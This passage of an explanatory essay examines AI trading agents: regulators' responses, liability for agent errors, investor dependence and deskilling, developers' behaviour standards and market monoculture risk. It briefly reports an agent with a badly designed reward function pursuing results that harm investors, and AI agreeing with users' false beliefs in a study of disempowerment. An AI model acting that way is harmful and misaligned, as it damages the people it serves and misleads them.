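On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent 13 questions about trading agents to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They asked whether the SEC had approved the launches or given guidance on them, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had considered that an agent might act on invented or manipulated information. They also raised the risk that many agents would make the same trades at once.

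Their sixth question, which bears most directly on the brokers' terms, is whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's own legal duties. Regulation Best Interest, for example, requires brokers to act in a private customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If the customer's own agent picked the share, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The agent's developer may not be a registered adviser, in which case Anna could receive what is effectively a personal recommendation without anyone owing her that duty.

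The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July. On 13 August, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported no public response, and Finder knew of none later that month. Atkins had earlier warned in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that the SEC could suffocate innovation if it was too inclined to treat novelty as suspect. His warning suggests some reluctance to write new rules, but it doesn't answer the question about existing ones.

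Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when their technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. It concerned technology that the firm used, so it fitted a broker's own in-app agent better than an outside agent chosen by the customer.

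According to Finder, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 report that an agent with a badly designed reward function could pursue results that harm investors. FINRA expects firms to have a framework for supervising such tools. Its rules apply to any technology a broker uses, but FINRA didn't write them with customers' own agents in mind.

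### British and European rules

British regulators have put more emphasis on the companies. On 30 October 2026, four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They included the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). They want businesses to consider how customers give an agent permission, how to disclose commercial interests behind its recommendations, and how customers can correct mistakes.

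Under the FCA's own statement of 24 November, regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must also understand how much autonomy a system has and what real-time controls it needs. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update that reduces human oversight can change a product's legal position even if its purpose stays the same. By that reasoning, a button that turns off trade approval should have its own legal review.

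Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain that week, but the British version couldn't see users' bank balances or investments, although the American version can, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Meta wants to add banking connections after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

But the British statements don't guarantee that Anna would get her money back. The FCA also told consumers to check what protection they have, "if any". And it isn't obvious which organisation has deployed an agent when one company built the model, another executes the trades and the customer connected the two.

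The regulators also published research on what consumers expect. Lewis Silkin reports that people want human oversight that can change the outcome, and that respondents called approval before action, spending limits and clear off switches essential. Brokers already offer most of these. Whether an approval step can change an outcome depends on what the customer knows when she uses it. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a post for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) similarly says of privacy that transparency may mean little if people don't learn the risks of the actions they authorise. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

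Two EU provisions address automated decisions and human oversight more directly, but neither fits private investing well. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, though she can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The typical case is a bank whose software refuses a loan, whereas an investor who tells her own agent to trade has usually agreed to the automation.

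In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court looked past the lender's formal right to decide, much as Aghion and Tirole would. But the lender was deciding about someone else, while Anna approves her own trades.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can override or stop them and can stay aware of automation bias. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not private investing. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the Act would apply to financial agents. Even if Article 14 did apply, awareness might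 not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

EU investment law is more relevant to Anna's case. A firm that gives advice or manages portfolios through an automated system is still responsible for assessing whether the result suits the customer. A broker that only executes orders from the customer's own agent has lighter duties, so EU law has a gap similar to the one in the American rules.

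### Where responsibility should fall

Brokers have a reasonable case for their terms. The customer chooses the agent, writes the instruction, decides how much money to risk and can disconnect the agent at any time. A broker that receives an unusual order can't easily tell whether the customer wants it or the agent has made a mistake. Nobody expects a broker to repay a customer who followed a friend's bad tip. If brokers had to refund losses, some customers would give their agents reckless instructions, keep the gains, and claim after a loss that the agent had misunderstood.

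Critics reply that these controls give the customer responsibility without enough means to exercise it. *AI Agents Are Gaining Power. Who Governs Them?*, an NDTV Profit opinion piece about organisations, argues that human approval means something only if the person has enough information, time and authority to challenge the action. Anna has the authority but often lacks the information and time. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, the Consumer Federation of America complains that agents get more data, trust and access, and "even less responsibility". The article's main concern is personalised pricing, but the complaint also applies to the brokers' terms.

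The critics are right that a single customer can't easily discover how often an agent fails. Suppose it gets one trade in 1,000 wrong. At one trade a week, Anna would wait about 19 years, on average, to see a mistake. Across 150,000 accounts like hers, there would be about 150 mistakes every week. A broker or AI company could find the pattern quickly if it looked, but Robinhood doesn't audit outside agents. Only Anna, though, can notice that a faultless trade no longer suits her plans.

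It would therefore make sense to divide responsibility by the kind of mistake. If Anna tells the agent to return to 60/40 and shares then soar, she should bear the missed gain, because the agent did what she asked. If the agent sells $84,000 of shares instead of $12,000, the companies that built and connected it should pay, because they can better prevent such errors and spread the cost. Records could settle many disputes. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can already compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did.

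This division works poorly for vague instructions. If Anna says "Invest this well", she can hardly prove that any trade departed from her instruction, so she would bear almost every loss when she had handed over the most judgement. A rule could require the agent to turn her words into limits before it trades, such as no more than 60% in shares and at least $20,000 in cash, and to get her agreement to them. She could then examine one decision without a deadline, and she or a regulator could check every later trade against those limits.

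## Dependence on one adviser, for a person and for a market

Written limits would also help Anna if she had to manage without her agent, because they would record what it was meant to do for her. She relies on the agent whenever she acts on its output or lets it act for her, but she depends on it only once she can no longer easily do without it or replace it. The difference is hard to see while the agent works and becomes obvious when it fails, changes or disappears.

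Suppose Anna's brother Mark also has $120,000, and the same agent keeps both portfolios at 60/40. Then the company that runs the agent closes the service. Anna has a page of notes with her target and her reasons for it, so she can take over in about an hour. Mark doesn't know what he owns or why. He needs several weeks to find another service, and if shares fall in the meantime, he has no plan to follow.

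A change of model can do more damage than a closure, because the user may not notice it. The two OpenAI models in the Korean pension experiment gave very different advice on risk. If a provider replaced one with the other, a customer who had only asked for "a sensible level of risk" could end up with a very different portfolio even though her wishes hadn't changed. Dependence also weakens a customer's position when a provider raises its prices. If replacing his agent would cost Mark $600 in time and fees, the provider could raise its annual charge by 0.5% of his savings, also $600, and he would need a year to recover the cost of leaving.

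People can avoid depending on one adviser without becoming financial experts. Mark could keep a human adviser who knows his plans, or a second service that he has already tried. But a backup only helps if it doesn't fail along with the original. Two apps built on the same model may stop working at the same time or give him the same bad advice.

### Skill after the AI is gone

The most direct evidence on whether people lose skill by working with AI comes from doctors who look for bowel cancer. During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors who had used AI did worse without it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software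 with those performed without it in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That is a large drop for three months, though the margin of error puts it anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. However, Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone to use AI or go without it, so detection may have fallen because of the season, an existing trend or a change in the patients. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

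A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
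|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues detected no change in either group between the first period and the last, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned from the software. They could have missed a modest loss, because the less experienced doctors were still gaining practice during the trial, which may have hidden a decline, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

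Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may lose some skill while they work with AI and regain it afterwards. If so, an investor who leaves some of her trades to an agent could be worse at the trades she makes herself than she would be after she stopped using it.

Neither study concerns money, and investors get much less practice than doctors. The Norwegians aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each period, but Anna might rebalance once a year. If she needs practice to regain a skill, that will take her a long time. Mark never had the skill to lose, but he can still become more dependent each year because the sum he doesn't know how to manage keeps growing.

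### Investors without ChatGPT

Studies of investors have used ChatGPT outages as natural experiments. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined outages during American trading hours. There were eight between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours, and they reduced trading volume by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Trading fell only after about half an hour, so investors had probably been using ChatGPT for research instead of placing orders through it. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news. Professional investors cut back more than private ones, which casts some doubt on the claim that chatbots help ordinary people catch up.

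*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) focused on private investors' trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute interval without ChatGPT with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same shares. Private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages.

These results show that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence of dependence. An investor who waits two hours for a chatbot to come back online may lose nothing. Neither study followed individual accounts, so it is unclear whether investors postponed their trades, made worse ones or switched to another chatbot. Some may have benefited from trading less.

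A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Even-Tov and colleagues studied investors during the same ban. According to Xiaoxue He's summary of their results, the ban made holdings more correlated and portfolios more volatile but did not affect abnormal performance, meaning returns beyond what the investments' risk would explain. One interpretation is that ChatGPT had been helping people to diversify.

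The Italian results come closer to showing dependence, since people evidently didn't replace everything they had lost. But the results don't show that anyone had become less skilled, because an investor who diversifies badly without ChatGPT may have diversified just as badly before it existed. To find out, researchers would have to compare her unaided decisions before she first used it with those she makes after losing it, as the Norwegian trial did with doctors.

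### The standard that developers have set

Robinhood's customers can choose between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models. The company doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it in ways that would be bad for them. Reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

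OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, discusses balancing the user's autonomy against precautions that stop the model from facilitating harm. There, autonomy mainly affects which requests the model should refuse. A model could respect Anna's autonomy in this sense by making every lawful trade she asks for, but she could still become dependent on it. Anthropic's standard addresses dependence more directly.

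Both companies are describing what they intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals. It also lets businesses restrict Claude to the main purpose of the products they build on it. A broker's Claude agent could therefore trade for a customer for years without ever discussing whether the customer wants to rely on it so much.

### A saver who never wants to learn

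Mark would rather coach his daughter's football team than read about bonds. He expects never to learn about investing and doesn't mind. By Anthropic's standard, he is like someone who wants code but doesn't want to learn to program. If Claude insisted on teaching him, it would override a reasonable choice about how to spend his weekends.

However, a person who can't program can often run the code and see whether it works. Mark may not find out for 25 years whether his portfolio suited him, so he has less evidence than that person for deciding whether he is content to rely on Claude.

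His answer will also depend on what he considers. If someone asks whether he is happy with his agent, he will probably say yes. He might hesitate if he learned that the agent chose his level of risk, that nobody else has looked at it, and that he would need weeks to replace the service. Suppose he hears all this, writes down when he will need the money, and asks Anna to look over his account once a year. If he still doesn't want to learn about investing, he has reflected on his reliance and endorsed it, so the standard permits it. Without the agent, he would invest no better than a beginner, but he has someone to turn to if it fails.

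Mark's case also shows some weaknesses in the standard. In most conversations, Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in Claude guessing that they would endorse relying on it. Years of following the agent may have shaped how Mark judges the arrangement. He might also approve of it at 42 and regret it at 67. Asking him directly every year, after showing him the unwelcome facts, would give better evidence than a guess.

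### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has some evidence on how often people hand over judgements that they might want to keep. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values. They used Clio, a tool that protects users' privacy, and rated each conversation for the potential to cause any of the three. In financial terms, the potential might look like this:

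- Distorted beliefs: the AI agrees with an investor that a share she loves can't fall.
- Distorted value judgements: she asks whether it would be selfish to retire at 60 instead of paying her son's rent, and adopts the AI's answer as her own.
- Distorted action: she has the AI decide whether to lend her cousin money, then sends the refusal it wrote.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers counted separately as a factor that makes disempowerment more likely. Rates were higher in personal subjects such as relationships and health than in technical ones. Some users treated Claude as a master and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including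 financial ones.

In feedback that users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, though they allow that many people may simply want to defer. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and one cluster of conversations included the remark "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up is therefore poor evidence of what a person would endorse on reflection.

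In the same feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The study can't show how many people were harmed, because the researchers mostly saw what users typed and not what they did next. It also can't measure dependence, because the researchers examined single conversations and dependence grows over many. They deliberately excluded the loss of a skill unless a person needs it to see her situation accurately or act on her values. For example, they don't count someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation. Mark's ignorance of bonds wouldn't count either, provided he knows roughly how much he could lose. If he believes that his savings can't fall by 30%, he is disempowered by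 this definition, even if he is content.

### Many users of one model

Even if Mark's reliance on a model is good for him, a million people relying on the same model could create a problem that none of them would have alone. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two employers choosing from the same applicants. Each can rank the applicants by its own method or use a more accurate shared algorithm. In some cases, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet they make worse hires on average when both use it than when neither does. This is because the employer that chooses second repeats the first one's mistakes if they share a ranking, whereas with its own ranking it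 would judge the remaining applicants independently.

Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that wide adoption of deep learning, the technique behind language models, could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected. They thought existing regulation would probably not be enough to deal with the risk.

The danger depends on how far people's mistakes are correlated. Suppose *n* investors each estimate what a share is worth. If the error of each has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

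σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As more investors join, the second part shrinks because their independent mistakes cancel out, but the first part stays the same. The table shows the result for 1,000 investors. The last column assumes that each investor is typically wrong by 20%.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001σ² | 0.6% |
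| 0.1 | 0.10σ² | 6.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.30σ² | 11.0% |
| 1 | σ² | 20.0% |

If the errors in investors' estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the average of 1,000 estimates is about as accurate as the average of three or four independent ones, and the average of a million would be hardly any more accurate.

People can reach that correlation without copying an AI outright. The Korean savers moved about 40% of the way towards the advice on average. Suppose 1,000 investors and an AI all had independent errors, typically of 20%, and each investor moved 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate. The investors' errors would then have a correlation of about 0.31. Each investor would have good reason to consult the AI, because their typical error would fall from 20% to 14.4%. But the error of their average estimate, and so of the price they set together, would rise from 0.6% to 8%.

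This example assumes that investors make independent mistakes, but real investors' mistakes are correlated because they read the same news and talk to one another. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, moving each estimate 40% of the way towards the AI's would reduce the error of their average from 11.0% to 10.4%. With a 40% weight on the AI, sharing it improves the average whenever people's own errors have a correlation above 0.25.

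That result also requires the AI to make different mistakes from the people who consult it, which it may not do. Professor Wu, who studies how investors use chatbots, says in an article from CUHK Business School in Hong Kong that generative AI mostly echoes existing market sentiment, and that users who trust its answers may together push up a share's price. An AI that repeats what investors already think wouldn't correct their shared mistakes.

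### August 2007

Investors can get into the same trouble without sharing any software. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses, although the overall stock market moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argued that one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Other funds held similar positions because they had analysed similar data in similar ways. The sales caused losses at these funds, and their rules for limiting losses then led them to sell too.

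A simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated lost nearly 7% over three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. Many funds couldn't wait for the recovery because they had borrowed heavily. If a fund holds positions worth five times its own money, a 7% loss on them wipes out 35% of that money.

Most private investors borrow far less than those funds, so they can usually wait for prices to recover. Mark has no lender to force him to sell. But an agent with a stop-loss rule would sell anyway, and if thousands of agents had the same rule, each sale could lower the price and trigger more sales. There are probably still too few trading agents to cause this in large companies' shares, since few of Robinhood's customers had opened an agent account by late September. A few hundred agents might be enough in a small company's shares, which trade much less.

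### Do language models trade alike?

Evidence on whether different models recommend similar portfolios is mixed. The two models in the Korean experiment disagreed. The three that Choukhmane and colleagues tested gave similar advice, but only on saving and broad funds. Two models could agree that a 30-year-old should own shares but disagree about which company's shares to buy.

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, used language models to repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding. Each trader in these experiments receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint to follow the others is herding. Xiaoxue He reports that the models relied more on their private hints than people had. However, Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit, which is roughly what many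 investors would ask of an agent.

This is reassuring about imitation, but it is little evidence about monoculture. The traders in these experiments receive different private hints, so a model that relies on its own hint will often act differently from the others. Agents that use the same model to read the same news have no such private hints, so they could all buy the same share without knowing that any other agent existed.

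The outage data are more relevant to that possibility. Xiaoxue He found that when ChatGPT was down, investors seemed to disagree more about individual shares, and share prices moved together less. The main market-wide factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns during the outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% and company-specific volatility by 12.1%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT turns scattered mistakes into shared ones, which investors can't escape by diversifying.

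There are several reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion. If ChatGPT pushed private investors to the same side of the market, the gap between their purchases and sales should have narrowed during outages. The study found that the gap fluctuated more, but it found no detectable change in its size. A 5.6% fall in private investors' trading also seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter by itself. Professionals lost access to ChatGPT during the same outages, so some of the change may be due to them. The study also had no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or what it answered.

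Cheng and colleagues also found smaller price movements during outages, but they attribute these to a lack of informed trading and conclude that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. The two studies disagree about whether ChatGPT improves prices, and the answer may depend on the share. In Xiaoxue He's data, the signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with plenty of recent news, where ChatGPT has more material from which to give varied answers.

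### Whether different users restore variety

Defenders of AI advice reply that people using the same model will get different answers because they bring different goals and questions to it. Anna is 52 and worried about a crash, her neighbour is 30 and saving for a house, and Mark wants his daughter to go to university.

Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed investors' exchanges with a chatbot and found that lasting differences between users explained most of the variation in its answers. But the overall tone of the answers about a share also moved with its price on the same day. A chatbot may therefore give its users different answers and still lean the same way for most of them. Choukhmane and colleagues found that users who write that they are worried about the economy tend to get advice to hold fewer shares.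 In a crash, many users would express that worry at the same time.

Investors with different goals and different portfolios can still all buy or sell at the same time if they rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 investors have $100,000 each and hold anywhere from 30% to 90% of it in shares, with an average of 60%. Then an update makes the model more pessimistic, and it advises all of them to reduce their percentage in shares by ten points. If they follow the advice, together they sell $10 million of shares, the same amount as if each had started with 60% in shares.

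Variety among models would help more than variety among goals. If half the investors copied one model and half another, and the models made independent errors of 20%, the typical error of the average would fall from 20% to about 14%. With ten such models it would be about 6%. Real models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the risk to markets depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. The framework includes how much agents differ, how closely their decisions are tied to execution, and how far they rely on the same infrastructure. It is theoretical, and Gong says the paper's small empirical study doesn't validate it. Still, the framework helps separate the effects of different remedies. For example, giving agents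 varied goals makes them differ, but it doesn't slow trades or reduce the number of customers who lose their adviser when one company's servers fail.

Similar trades can also be harmless or even useful. If a million agents rebalance to fixed targets, they all sell shares after a rise and buy them after a fall, which tends to steady prices. A million agents that chase recent winners would have the opposite effect. Rebalancing could still disrupt the market if all the agents traded in the last five minutes of the month, but brokers could spread the orders over several days.

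Anna can't tell from her own account whether many other agents are making the same trades as hers. Her broker could find out by counting how many customers' agents buy or sell the same share on the same day and comparing the result with the trades of customers who don't use agents. With figures from several brokers, regulators could begin to answer Foster and Sherman's question about many agents making the same trade at once.
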